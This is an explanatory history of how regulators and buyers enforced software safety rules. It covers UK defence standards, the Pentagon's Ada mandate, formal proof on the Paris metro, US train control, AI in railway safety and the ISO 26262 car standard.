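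Thomas, who co-founded Praxis, heard an objection to formal proofs at National Air Traffic Services (NATS), which runs much of Britain's air traffic control. NATS was considering a new system built with Z and SPARK, and somebody at the meeting warned that if it gave formal proofs to its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, the regulator might always expect such strong evidence in future. NATS bought the system anyway, and this is only one remark that an advocate remembered. Still, it suggests why a company might resist formal methods even on a project where they would pay for themselves.

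### Obsolete, then reissued

On 1 August 1997, the ministry replaced the interim standard with a full version, which kept the requirement for formal methods and included several examples from SHOLIS. However, the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005 (Jolliffe, 2014, *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*). A rewritten 00-56, first issued in December 2004, was supposed to cover software as well.

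The new 00-56 required a safety case but let the supplier choose the methods, as Menon, Hawkins and colleagues explain in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*. A supplier could still offer proofs as evidence, but no longer had to. Safety therefore depended much more on the judgement of whoever assessed the argument, and the Nimrod's worthless safety case shows how badly that judgement can fail.

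The decision was part of a wider review of the ministry's safety standards. McDermid, in *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards*, attributes the suggestions for change to industry's experience with the standards and to an internal reform called the Standards Breakthrough process. There was a reasonable argument for more flexibility, because armed forces buy a lot of equipment whose software already exists, and a rule about how to develop software is awkward to apply to finished software. A safety case can draw on other evidence, such as tests or a record of service.

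But the ministry dropped the old requirements before it had anything specific to replace them with. Jolliffe writes that the guidance on software expected under 00-56 "proved elusive" despite several attempts. In 2009 a group at the University of York produced guidance on judging a software safety case, but left out instructions on how to develop the software because those would have conflicted with the new approach. Meanwhile 00-55 remained one of the most downloaded defence standards.

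The companies had wanted mandatory proof dropped since 1989, and after the ministry dropped it, suppliers went years without detailed software requirements in its place. The change looks more like a weakening of the rules than the removal of a rule that had never helped, although the ministry may have had other reasons too.

The ministry reissued 00-55 in December 2014 with five objectives. Suppliers must, for example, define safety requirements for the software, demonstrate that it meets them, and provide more confidence where the risk is greater. DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's procurement arm, explains that suppliers are to meet these objectives through open standards, such as DO-178 and IEC 61508. The ministry had once tried to be stricter than civil industry, but both of these are civil standards and neither makes proof compulsory.

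### A reactor and eight helicopters

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, also wanted formal verification, and got it at Sizewell B. This was the first British reactor with a programmable primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The American company Westinghouse had written the system's software, about 100,000 lines of code, without a formal specification.

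Analysts in Britain had to translate Westinghouse's specification documents into mathematics by hand. They wrote a program to convert the code into a form that MALPAS could analyse, then compared the converted code with the mathematics. The work ran from January 1989 to 1993 and cost £7 million, and the team grew to more than 80 people. Jones and Thomas call the verification partial and consider the project a lesson in how not to do it, since most of the expense came from adding the mathematics afterwards. The operator paid because it needed the regulator's permission to run the reactor.

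The ministry faced a similar problem with its Chinook Mk3 helicopters. In 1995 it ordered 14 Chinooks from Boeing and had eight modified for special forces, with a new mixture of cockpit electronics. The eight met the contract when Boeing delivered them in December 2001. But the National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) found that the ministry could not use them on operations, mainly because there was too little evidence that the cockpit software met British defence standards. The contract had not required anyone to analyse the software against those standards, although the interim 00-55 had been in force for four years when the ministry placed the order.

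The nuclear industry had done the analysis afterwards, but the ministry could not easily do the same. The Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) blamed the "appalling decision" to buy the Chinook Mk3 without securing access to the source code. The helicopters could fly only in clear weather and above 500 feet, according to Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004). Replacing 00-55 did not help the Chinook Mk3, which Menon and colleagues name as a project that suffered from the lack of guidance under the new 00-56.

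The ministry did not simply waive the requirement for evidence, even when troops in Afghanistan were short of helicopters. It spent years on a plan to fix the Mk3s, then abandoned it in 2007 and decided to convert them to the simpler Mk2 standard. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters* (2008) put the total cost at about £422 million, up from an original estimate of £259 million. The delay was also dangerous, because troops made more journeys by road and crews on special operations flew older Chinooks with an added night-vision package that made them harder to handle.

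So the ministry was willing to ground its own helicopters because it lacked evidence about their software, but it had not made sure that the contract would provide any. At Sizewell, the regulator was separate from the buyer and could insist on the analysis before the reactor ran. The ministry was both the buyer and the authority that had to clear the aircraft. By the time it grounded the Mk3s over concerns about their software, Boeing had already delivered what the contract specified.

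## Why was the Pentagon's Ada requirement ignored?

Like Britain's defence ministry, the US Department of Defense tried to use its position as a buyer to change how suppliers wrote software. In 1987 it made one programming language, Ada, the standard for nearly all its new software. Seven years later only about a third of the code in its weapon systems was in Ada, and in 1997 the department dropped the requirement. Managers could choose another language without penalty, and they had more reason to as the commercial software industry outgrew the Pentagon.

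### One language instead of 450

The best account of what went wrong is *Ada and Beyond* (National Research Council, 1997), written by a committee that the Pentagon asked for advice. It cites an estimate that military programmers in the 1970s used at least 450 languages and dialects. Some were specific to a single project or contractor, and often only the original developer could maintain a system. It made little sense to build good tools for languages with so few users. The cost of the Pentagon's computer systems rose by 51% between 1968 and 1973, even though hardware was getting much cheaper.

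The Pentagon decided that no existing programming language suited the software inside weapons and other equipment, so it had a new one designed. Ada came out in 1980 and became a standard in 1983. Its main purpose was to save money, but its designers also wanted it to catch mistakes early. For example, a programmer can declare heights in feet and heights in metres to be different types of number. If somebody later tries to add them, the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, will reject the program. Ada also checks for some mistakes as the program runs. If a program tries to read the eleventh item in a list of ten, Ada reports an error that the programmer can write code to handle, while a program in C may carry on with whatever is next in memory.

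### An order that nobody enforced

In 1983 the Pentagon required Ada for new mission-critical software, but most new systems still used other languages. The Department of Defense's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987) made Ada the only language for weapons, intelligence and military command, and the default for everything else. A manager who wanted another language had to apply for a waiver, with an analysis of the system's lifetime costs and the risks to its performance and schedule. The alternative had to come from an approved list, which included COBOL and Fortran but not C. Commercial software was exempt if the Pentagon neither modified nor maintained it.

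Congress thought the move to Ada was happening too slowly and wrote the requirement into law, effective June 1991. Even then, the armed services disagreed about what it meant. The congressional audit report *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (GAO, 1991) found that some policies required a waiver for any code in another language, while others required one only when such code exceeded a certain share of the program.

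Few managers applied for waivers. The National Research Council counted 31 from 1992 onwards, 14 each in the Navy and Air Force and three in the Army. Yet C, which had never been on the approved list, made up 22% of the mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages in 1994. Some of that code may have been older than the 1987 order, but the council's committee still concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver process.

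Applications to use another language went to very senior officials, and managers feared that asking would reflect badly on them. This fear was probably misplaced, since the officials granted most requests, but it led some managers to use Ada where another language would have been cheaper. The officials could handle the requests only because most managers did not apply. The committee found that they lacked the expertise to judge all the requests they would have received if everybody had obeyed.

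Developers who ignored the Ada requirement risked little. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) noted that no Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who used other languages without a waiver. Officials considered waivers separately from the formal milestone reviews that major programmes had to pass, so a weapons programme could ignore the Ada rule and still pass. In aviation, by contrast, an aircraft maker that ignores DO-178 may not get its certificate.

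### Why managers wanted another language

Good Ada compilers did not exist for several years after 1980, and the early ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. When a new microprocessor appeared, a C compiler usually came first and an Ada compiler often came last. By 1996 a free compiler had greatly improved matters, but many organisations had rejected Ada in the mid-1980s, had since invested heavily in other languages, and were unwilling to reconsider it.

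Few students learned Ada. A 1996 survey of more than 2,300 colleges and universities worldwide found that only 285 offered any course in it. Only six of the 53 leading American computer science departments did. Until shortly before the study, even the military academies taught programming in other languages.

Ada programmers were scarce as a result. The National Research Council cites an estimate of 90,000 in the United States, under 5% of the 1.92 million professionals. The committee also counted more than 1,000 mentions of languages and tools in job advertisements in two newspapers. Ada accounted for fewer than 3% of them, and C and C++ for more than 23% each.

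Ada was also harder to use with commercial components. A program that uses a commercial database, for example, needs an interface, which is a set of definitions for calling the database's functions. Vendors usually supplied one for C, but an Ada version often arrived months or years later and cost more. Contractors could write their own, though they then had to update it whenever the vendor changed the product.

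Engineers also had career reasons to avoid Ada. Most software jobs were commercial, and defence companies were laying people off, so an engineer who thought Ada was best for a project might still prefer to gain experience in C++ or Java. This probably mattered less to weapons specialists, because employers valued their knowledge of the weapons more than their experience with a particular programming language.

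### The Pentagon loses its buying power

These obstacles reinforced each other. Toolmakers had little reason to invest in Ada because it had few users, and the poor tools and lack of jobs gave students little reason to learn it. A dominant customer could have broken this cycle by insisting on Ada. The Pentagon was dominant in the 1970s, and its need for software did not shrink afterwards, but the commercial market grew so much faster that by the 1990s the Pentagon was still a large customer but no longer a dominant one.

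The change affected suppliers' support for Ada. In the mid-1980s, most hardware makers tried to ensure that an Ada compiler existed for their machines. A decade later, according to the National Research Council, this task seemed to have fallen to individual contractors. Even companies that preferred Ada on its merits might not use it. Xerox compared four languages for large embedded software systems and judged Ada the best on features, implementation and cost, but continued to write most of this software in C and C++.

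Market growth explains only part of why the requirement was ignored, since Ada's compilers were at their worst in the early 1980s, when the Pentagon had more influence. The Pentagon could also have spent more to offset its loss of influence. Instead, it planned to cut its support for Ada from $10 million in 1994 to almost nothing in 1998, while still requiring people to use it. Aviation authorities never lost influence this way, because their power doesn't depend on how much software they buy.

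Contractors' resentment made matters worse. In *From Art Form to Engineering Discipline*, a history of American military software standards, McDonald (2010) writes that many developers saw the standards as an attack on their professional judgement. He concludes that the failure of the whole effort "showed the limits of the DoD's control".

### The Perry memorandum

In June 1994 the defence secretary, William Perry, decided that the Pentagon should follow the commercial market wherever it could, to get cheaper equipment and better access to commercial technology. The Pentagon then had 31,000 specifications and standards for military items, according to the White House's *New Ways of Doing Business*. Under Perry's memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), buyers had to specify the performance they needed or, if that was impractical, cite a civil standard.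 They could use a military standard only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver". Britain's defence ministry later took a similar approach when it reissued Def Stan 00-55.

The memorandum did not mention Ada, but contracts usually cited the language by its military number, MIL-STD-1815A, so managers, who had previously needed a waiver to avoid Ada, now seemed to need one to require it. Two months later, two senior officials sent the services a memorandum to clear up the confusion, which Bassman (1994) posted to an online discussion group. They explained that Ada was also an American and an international civil standard, so contracts could cite those numbers instead.

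This removed the formal conflict, but the trade journalist Keller reported that many companies had already taken Perry's preference for commercial products as "wholesale license to scrap Ada programs".

### Fifteen million dollars or nothing

Ada still had some success. The Pentagon had about 50 million lines of it in weapon systems, more than in any other language, and in its information systems Ada was second only to COBOL. The National Research Council therefore recommended keeping the requirement for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, and dropping it for everything else. It wanted to replace the separate waiver process with a review of each project's software plans. Major programmes would have to pass this review before reaching their main milestones, so approval to proceed would finally depend partly on the choice of language.

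The committee also told the Pentagon to spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools, training and support, or else drop the requirement entirely. It supported the figure with a simple calculation. Suppose programmers change 8% of the 50 million lines each year, at $40 a line. Better tools then cut the cost by 8%, and more experienced programmers cut it by another 8%:

50 million × 0.08 × $40 = $160 million a year

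$160 million × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ $135 million a year

The $25 million saving exceeds the $15 million spent. The committee chose low figures for the amount of code changed and the cost per line, but it had to assume that the spending would improve tools and experience enough to produce that saving. Its members also included representatives of two companies that sold Ada products.

Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary who had asked for the study, ended the requirement on 29 April 1997. In *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997), he told managers to choose a language on engineering grounds, with Ada as one candidate, and said they no longer needed a waiver to use another. He made no exception for weapons. Keller reports that Paige expected engineers to accept Ada more readily once nobody was forcing it on them. Ralph Crafts, who worked for an Ada vendor, told Keller that the change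 meant little because the Pentagon had never enforced the mandate.

The Pentagon asked for no money for its Ada office in the 1998 budget, and the Senate Armed Services Committee pointed out that this contradicted the study's advice. The office, which had a budget of about $4 million a year, was due to close in late September 1998, according to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office*. An association of Ada vendors was to take over compiler testing, although a former head of the office doubted that vendors could settle the difficult cases.

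### Were the managers right to ignore it?

Many projects building payroll, logistics and similar systems probably had good reason to ignore the Ada requirement. When the Pentagon commissioned Ada, it had to pay for most of its software to be written from scratch. By the 1990s it could buy much of what it needed, and tools such as Visual Basic were much faster for building small and medium-sized information systems. The National Research Council found that obeying the rule had led to some poor decisions. For instance, projects often avoided useful screen-design tools because they did not produce Ada.

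The case is harder to judge for weapons. The National Research Council collected these figures on defects per thousand lines of code:

| Software | Ada | C | C++ | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and programming tools | 0.10 | 0.68 | – | – |
| NASA engineering software | 2.1 | – | – | 4.8 |
| Military information systems | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | – |
| Embedded weapon systems | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | – |

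Ada has the fewest defects in every row, but the languages need different numbers of lines to do the same task. On the committee's average figures, Ada needs 71 lines for a task that takes 53 in C++. That difference would cancel Ada's advantage over C++ in military information systems, though not in weapons. In another dataset, which covered telecommunications software and was adjusted for how much the software did, C++ was slightly ahead of Ada.

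The first row comes from the most careful comparison, which covered more than a million lines in each language and checked whether differences in staff or complexity could explain the result. But the programmers were unusually capable, and they were not writing weapons software. NASA at first credited Ada with large savings from reusing code, then achieved similar savings in Fortran with the same methods. Boeing chose Ada for its airliners, though the Pentagon did not require it to, and used it in 60% of the systems on the 777. Boeing found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems it had.

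The committee admitted that the data were insufficient on their own, and that perhaps only the good projects had reported any. It relied partly on its members' judgement when it concluded that Ada was better for weapons. The Aerospace Industries Association also said its members had benefited greatly from Ada, but wanted the mandate to end so that developers could choose.

The committee's best argument for keeping the mandate in weapons was that the Pentagon mostly chose suppliers by the cost of developing each system, and its managers often knew too little about software to reject a cheap but fragile design. A manager could therefore save money on a project by ignoring the Ada rule and leave a larger bill for whoever maintained the software later.

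## How did railways make strict software rules stick?

Britain's defence ministry stopped demanding mathematical proof of software in 2005, but the Paris metro has relied on it since 1998. The European railway standard, EN 50128, strongly encourages proof for the most critical software but does not require it. Proof took hold in Paris mainly because RATP, the state-owned company that runs the metro, wanted it and employed people who could check suppliers' work.

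### What EN 50128 asks for

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, published EN 50128 in 2001 and revised it in 2011. It covers software that controls and protects trains, including interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, and automatic train protection, which brakes a train that is going too fast or too far. Its 2023 successor, EN 50716, also covers software in the trains themselves, according to *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (Ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026). CENELEC will withdraw the old standard only after Europe has fully adopted the new one.

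DO-178 mostly sets objectives, while EN 50128 has tables of techniques. AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128* explains how the tables grade each technique at each integrity level:

| Grade | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Use it |
| Highly recommended | Use it, or explain the choice of an alternative |
| Recommended | Consider it |
| Not recommended | Avoid it, or explain why it is needed |

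The standard highly recommends formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but a developer with a good enough explanation can leave them out, although Ter Beek and colleagues at one point call them mandatory. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 years of formal methods at RATP*, points out that the standard also allows a process based entirely on testing.

The standard requires a lot of paperwork. AdaCore lists 46 documents across the phases of a project, from planning to maintenance. Developers must also justify their tools, and the rules are strictest for tools such as compilers, because a faulty compiler can put an error into the finished program.

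An assessor then judges whether the software meets its integrity level. The assessor must be independent of the project and normally of the supplier, though the safety authority can accept someone from elsewhere in the supplier's or customer's organisation.

### Where its legal force comes from

On main lines, European law gives EN 50128 its force. A 2016 directive sets essential requirements for the railway, including safety. Binding regulations called technical specifications for interoperability add the detail. The one on signalling lists EN 50128 among the standards that developers can use to show they have managed the risks.

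Another regulation, the common safety method, applies to any significant change to the railway. Whoever proposes the change must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. They can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the design with a similar system already known to be safe, or estimate the risk directly. An independent assessment body reviews the work. A national authority or the EU's railway agency must then authorise the equipment before anyone can use it. As with DO-178, developers can propose another method, but they still need the authority's approval.

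Metros are outside the directive, so Paris has a separate French approval system. According to Bonvoisin's slides for the same talk, *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2017), a new urban line has needed a report from an independent assessor since 2002 before the state will authorise it. The assessor checks the system against the regulations, the European railway standards and the state of the art. But RATP opened its first line with fully proved safety software in 1998, before either the French rules or EN 50128 existed.

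### A year's delay on the RER A

RATP's interest in proof began with SACEM, its first train protection system to depend on software. Development started in 1977, and the system protects trains on the RER A, a suburban line that crosses Paris. After the engineers had validated the program, which had more than 60,000 lines, track tests revealed unsafe behaviour.

RATP brought in experts, including the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. They worked backwards from the finished code, writing a mathematical specification of what it should do and trying to prove that the code met it. *B* (Pelhate, 2001), a presentation by the head of RATP's safety software workshop, reports that they found about 20 errors in the design and code. Correcting them delayed the system's entry into service by a year, to 1989.

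RATP's accounts differ on the number of unsafe bugs. Dmitrieva (2014), in *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*, reports ten. Even ten would have been alarming in software that had passed its tests. According to Bonvoisin, RATP had detected no unsafe behaviour in SACEM after 26 years of operation.

### Line 14

Checking finished software by hand was slow, so RATP wanted its next system proved correct during development. Abrial had devised the B method for doing this. In 1993 RATP paid to turn the software tools for B into an industrial product, Atelier B. Two years later it required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for the train protection software on Météor, the new driverless line 14.

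In B, engineers begin with a simple model of what the system does and the properties that must always hold. For platform doors, one property might be that they open only when a train is standing at the platform. The engineers then add detail in stages, such as how the software uses sensors to detect that the train has stopped. At each stage, a tool generates small theorems called proof obligations. Proving them shows that every operation preserves the required properties and that the detailed model does not contradict the simpler one. Once the model is detailed enough, another tool translates it into ordinary code.

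The model for line 14 had about 115,000 lines, which produced 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proof obligations. The tools proved more than 90% of the obligations automatically, and engineers guided the proofs of the rest. They didn't test the pieces of the safety software separately, but still tested them together and tested the system as a whole.

The line opened in October 1998. Lecomte (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, reports that nobody had found a bug in the safety software after the proofs were finished, either in testing or in service, and that it was still at version 1.0. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) also reports no bugs since the opening. Lecomte works for ClearSy, which develops Atelier B, so he has an interest in the method's success. But RATP, which would have had to deal with any fault, also says the software has never needed modification.

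Proof apparently did not make the software much more expensive. Pelhate says it cost about the same as software developed and tested conventionally. Siemens, which took over Matra's business, later used B on New York's Canarsie line, where trains with and without the new equipment shared the track. Siemens's engineers expected the method to be a burden but concluded that the total cost, including certification, was lower than with conventional methods.

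Siemens and Alstom could both spread the cost over many customers. Leuschel (2024) writes in *Programming in B* that Siemens has adapted the line 14 product for many other metros, and that about 100 lines use an Alstom product developed with B.

ClearSy also used B on a much smaller project, a controller for platform doors at three stations on line 13. The model had 3,500 lines and about 1,000 proof obligations. The tools proved 90% of these automatically, and the engineers finished the rest in two days. The doors then served about 96,000 trains over eight months without an observed fault. But the safety case and development documents came to about 900 pages, so the proofs were probably a small part of the work of compliance, at least on this project.

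### When RATP could no longer insist on B

In the early 2000s, RATP began replacing signalling across the metro. Only Alstom and Siemens used B, and European procurement rules did not allow a public company to favor particular suppliers. RATP asked for B or "another method should it present an equivalent proving capacity", but later had to remove even that clause, according to *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (Blanc and Ordioni, 2019). EN 50128 probably weakened RATP's position, because a supplier could point out that the standard accepted software checked only by testing.

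RATP responded by finding a way to prove safety properties of software that suppliers had developed without B. It commissioned a toolset called Prover Certifier and provided it to two suppliers, Ansaldo and Thales, who could use it without changing how they wrote their programs. From 2010 RATP also did such proofs itself, using a method it calls PERF. Its engineers translate a supplier's finished code into a mathematical model, write down the safety properties the code should have, and try to prove them with a tool.

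The tool relies on induction. Blanc and Ordioni give the example of a counter that starts at 0, rises by one each cycle and returns to 0 after reaching 10. To prove that the counter always stays between 0 and 10, the tool first checks the starting value. It then checks that if the counter is in range during one cycle, it will be in range during the next. From 10 it goes to 0, and from any lower number it rises to at most 10. More generally, for a property P:

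P holds at the start, and

if P holds in one cycle, it holds in the next.

Together, these two facts cover a run of any length, whereas a test covers only the cycles it runs. One of Dmitrieva's railway examples concerns points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. The software must not command the points to move while a train is on them. If a property like this does not hold, the tool produces a sequence of events that violates it, and the engineers work out whether those events could really happen. Sometimes the tool cannot decide whether the property holds, and the engineers have to supply extra facts.

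Bonvoisin writes that every use of PERF had revealed unsafe bugs that the supplier's own validation had missed, in time to fix them before the system entered service. He gives no details of the bugs, so it is hard to judge how dangerous they were. The first use on a system costs about as much as a conventional assessment, because the tools must be adapted to the supplier's methods. Checking later versions is much cheaper. RATP estimates that replacing validation tests with proof reduced the overall validation work by about 25%.

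Competition rules prevented RATP from requiring suppliers to use formal proof, but RATP could still use it to check their software. To do so, RATP needed access to the code, which Britain's defence ministry had failed to secure for its Chinook Mk3 helicopters.

### Why it worked in Paris

RATP expects to run its lines for decades, so it benefits from spending more on software that will need fewer corrections. Unlike the Pentagon's programme managers, it has to pay for maintenance itself, and it would also have to deal with the consequences of an accident or a long closure on one of its lines.

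RATP also has the expertise to judge what it buys. Its software assessment laboratory, which the French accreditation body has accredited, dates from around 1990 and had 30 staff in 2014, half of them engineers or people with doctorates. When the 2002 rules brought in outside assessors, RATP could have relied on them and closed the laboratory. It chose to keep making its own assessments, so two separate groups examine a supplier's safety evidence.

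The concentration of the metro market also helped. According to Lecomte, Alstom and Siemens had 80% of the world's metro business in 2007, so persuading two companies to use B was enough to spread it widely. The Pentagon could not spread Ada by persuading so few companies.

Railway equipment changes slowly, too. RATP had doubts about its first computerised interlockings partly because their commercial computers would last no more than 20 years. It began developing a new design based on relays, a much older technology, and planned to prove that design safe as well. Because equipment stays in place for so long, engineers have time to learn a difficult method and use it again.

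### Where proof has not spread

Most railway software developers still do not use formal methods. Ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi acknowledge this in *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems*, even though they consider rail by far the most successful field for these methods. A survey by a European research project found that the signalling industry's main obstacle to using formal methods was the effort of learning them. They have a reputation for being too difficult for "ordinary engineers". RATP itself decided that B was unsuitable for interlocking, partly because it was so unlike anything signalling engineers knew.

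Lack of economic benefit may not be the main reason. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a study in another European project that projected benefits of about five times the cost. But that was a forecast from a project meant to demonstrate formal methods, and a company would have to pay for training long before it saw most of the savings.

Proof also has limits that better training would not remove. It can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Engineers on one Alstom system used B to prove that the software followed its specification, but they needed a separate model of the trains and track to check that the specified calculations would keep trains apart. A system can also fail because of the data it receives, as on the Cambrian line in Wales in 2017, when trains ran without their temporary speed limits.

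Proof tools can check data too. In a trial at Siemens, engineers deliberately put what they thought were three errors into a set of configuration data, and the tool found four. Secrecy between suppliers is harder to overcome. RATP wanted equipment from different suppliers to be interchangeable, but the suppliers would not share with one another the reasoning behind some of their safety requirements. RATP had to rely on expert review for those requirements until it began a project to prove them formally.

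### America's wait for automatic braking

American railways took much longer to adopt automatic train protection. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began recommending it after two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. But the board can only make recommendations, and most railways did not install it for nearly four decades.

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train whose driver had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within five weeks, Congress passed a law requiring positive train control, which automatically stops a train before it collides with another, takes a curve too fast or enters a section where people are working. Main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic materials had to have it by the end of 2015.

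The railways missed the deadline. They had to make their systems work on one another's tracks, obtain radio frequencies and equip thousands of locomotives. They also objected to the cost, which the Federal Railroad Administration had estimated at about twenty times that of the accidents the system would prevent. As the deadline approached, several railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals rather than break the law. Congress extended the deadline to 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. By December 2020, the system was working on all the required lines, which covered more than 57,000 miles.

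In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after entering a curve at about twice the speed limit, killing eight people. Investigators concluded that positive train control, which had been delayed, would have prevented the accident.

Congress got the railways to spend billions of dollars on a system they had resisted for decades, so the law was binding in the end. But the deadline was hard to enforce because the trains were already running, and stopping them would have hurt passengers and businesses across the country. Keeping SACEM out of service for another year was much less disruptive, because trains on the RER A could run without it.

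### AI on the railway

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, all from Alstom, write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the rail industry's strict rules currently confine AI to uses that are not safety-critical, such as predicting when track equipment will need maintenance.

They compare the accuracy of typical models, between 80 and 99%, with the failure rates that railway standards allow. A SIL 4 function must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. A model that made one decision an hour and got 99% right would make a mistake about every four days. That is a million times the SIL 4 limit for dangerous failures, although many of the mistakes would be harmless and other equipment could catch some of the rest.

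No standard yet explains how to close this gap. International guidance from 2024 covers AI in safety systems generally, and a more detailed specification is in preparation. The EU's AI Act treats many railway uses as high-risk, but Lefebvre Renard and colleagues find that the law and the standards together do not give clear instructions for safety-critical applications.

They suggest building on methods from other industries. One is to define the conditions in which a model may operate and detect when it is outside them. A system that inspects photographs of welds, for instance, might accept only images within a certain range of brightness and rotated by no more than 30 degrees. Another is to calculate how much an input *x* can change without changing the model's answer *f*(*x*). The guarantee has this form, where *c* is the size of the safe margin:

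*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every change δ smaller than *c*

If the margin is too small, the system can hand the decision to a person or a simpler backup. But the guarantee does not show that the original answer was right, so it covers only part of what an assessor would need to know.

AI may enter railway safety work first as an aid to engineers. Ter Beek and colleagues expect language models to help turn written requirements into mathematics, suggest steps in a proof and explain why a proof failed. They do not expect suppliers to put such models inside safety-critical equipment, because the models are too unpredictable. A model used as an aid would not need certification itself, because a proof tool would check its output. This could make formal methods much easier for ordinary engineers to use. Railway experts would still have to check the translated requirements, because a tool can correctly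 prove that software meets a mistranslated requirement.

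## Why did carmakers adopt standards that no law required?

Carmakers adopted two voluntary software standards, MISRA C and ISO 26262, because they had helped to write ISO 26262, could impose both on suppliers by contract, and feared having to defend their software in court. Unlike an airliner or a new metro line, an American car doesn't need an authority's approval before it carries passengers. Its maker declares that it meets the federal vehicle standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require a recall later if it finds a dangerous defect.

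### Cars without a gate

The federal standards require cars to have certain features, such as brakes and air bags, and set minimum levels of performance. They do not tell makers how to design, analyse or test their electronics, according to the National Academies' *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics*, a chapter of a 2012 study. Van Eikema Hommes explains that each standard specifies a test that both the maker and NHTSA can run. Such a test can easily measure a car's stopping distance, but it can miss the worst software faults, which may appear only in rare circumstances.

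European countries approve each type of car before sale. When ISO 26262 appeared, European law listed more than 50 topics for approval, and carmakers had to present evidence of their safety analyses, usually to independent auditors. United Nations rules on braking and steering, which Europe applies, also require carmakers to document how complex electronic controls work and what they do when they fail. But none of these rules made ISO 26262 compulsory.

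### A safer way to write C

Most car software is written in C, which many Pentagon contractors preferred to Ada. C makes some mistakes easy to make and hard to spot, and different compilers can treat the same code differently. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a British group, published general guidelines for vehicle software in 1994. In 1998 it added MISRA C, 127 rules that restrict programmers to a safer part of the language.

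One rule concerns conditions joined by "and" (written &&) or "or" (written ||). In *Systems and Software Engineering Standards for the Automotive Domain*, the General Motors engineer Joseph D'Ambrosio gives this example:

Not allowed: `if (x == 0 && ishigh)`

Allowed: `if ((x == 0) && ishigh)`

Both lines do the same thing, so code can break a MISRA rule and still work correctly. The extra parentheses make the programmer's intention clear, which matters more in longer conditions, where it is easy to misjudge how C will group the terms.

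MISRA C was much cheaper to adopt than Ada, the language the Pentagon had asked its contractors to switch to. Companies could keep their compilers, programmers and much of their old code, and tools could check many of the rules automatically.

### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO 26262, published in November 2011, adapts IEC 61508 to cars and recommends MISRA C for programming. The first edition applied to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes, and the 2018 edition added trucks, buses and motorcycles.

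Engineers first identify what could happen if a system malfunctions. They then score each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous) and controllability (whether the driver or others could avoid the harm):

| Score | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of people could avoid harm |
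| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90 to 99% could |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1 to 10% | Under 90% could |
| 4 | – | Over 10% | – |

The standard has a lookup table for combining the scores, but adding them gives the same answer. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. If the total is below 7 or any score is zero, the company's ordinary quality controls are enough.

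Suppose a fault opens the throttle fully in town traffic. Somebody could die, so severity is 3. Cars spend much of their time in traffic, so exposure is 4. If fewer than 90% of drivers could stop safely, controllability is 3:

3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D

Now suppose both rear lights go out at night. An engineer might score severity at 2, exposure at 4 and controllability at 1, because drivers behind have headlights and can usually see the car:

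2 + 4 + 1 = 7, or ASIL A

The controllability score is the easiest to dispute. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) cites NHTSA measurements of how hard a driver must press the brake pedal to hold a car against a fully open throttle. The driver needed 15 to 44 pounds of force with power assistance, but an average of 175 pounds after using up the assistance by pumping the brakes. An engineer who assumed that nearly everyone would brake firmly at once could score controllability at 1, which would lower the throttle fault's rating from ASIL D to B with no change to the car.

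Van Eikema Hommes found a similar problem with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. On a tightly curved exit ramp, its radar may stop detecting that car. A collision could be fatal, but low scores for exposure and controllability put the hazard below ASIL A. Van Eikema Hommes questioned what evidence supported the controllability score. But the standard requires engineers to grade each hazard by its worst situation, so the final grade could be higher.

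ISO 26262 also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. A car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, and later standards for automated driving are meant to cover those hazards.

### From the committee to the supplier

Carmakers and suppliers from Europe, Asia and North America wrote ISO 26262 together. Their engineers knew what large companies already did, and the standard they wrote was fairly close to that practice. D'Ambrosio summarises a study in which companies said the standard fitted a mature development process and was easy to implement. General Motors had used it for the battery of the Chevrolet Volt. The companies' complaints included the amount of documentation, the difficulty of justifying so many software tools, and differences in how companies graded the same hazard.

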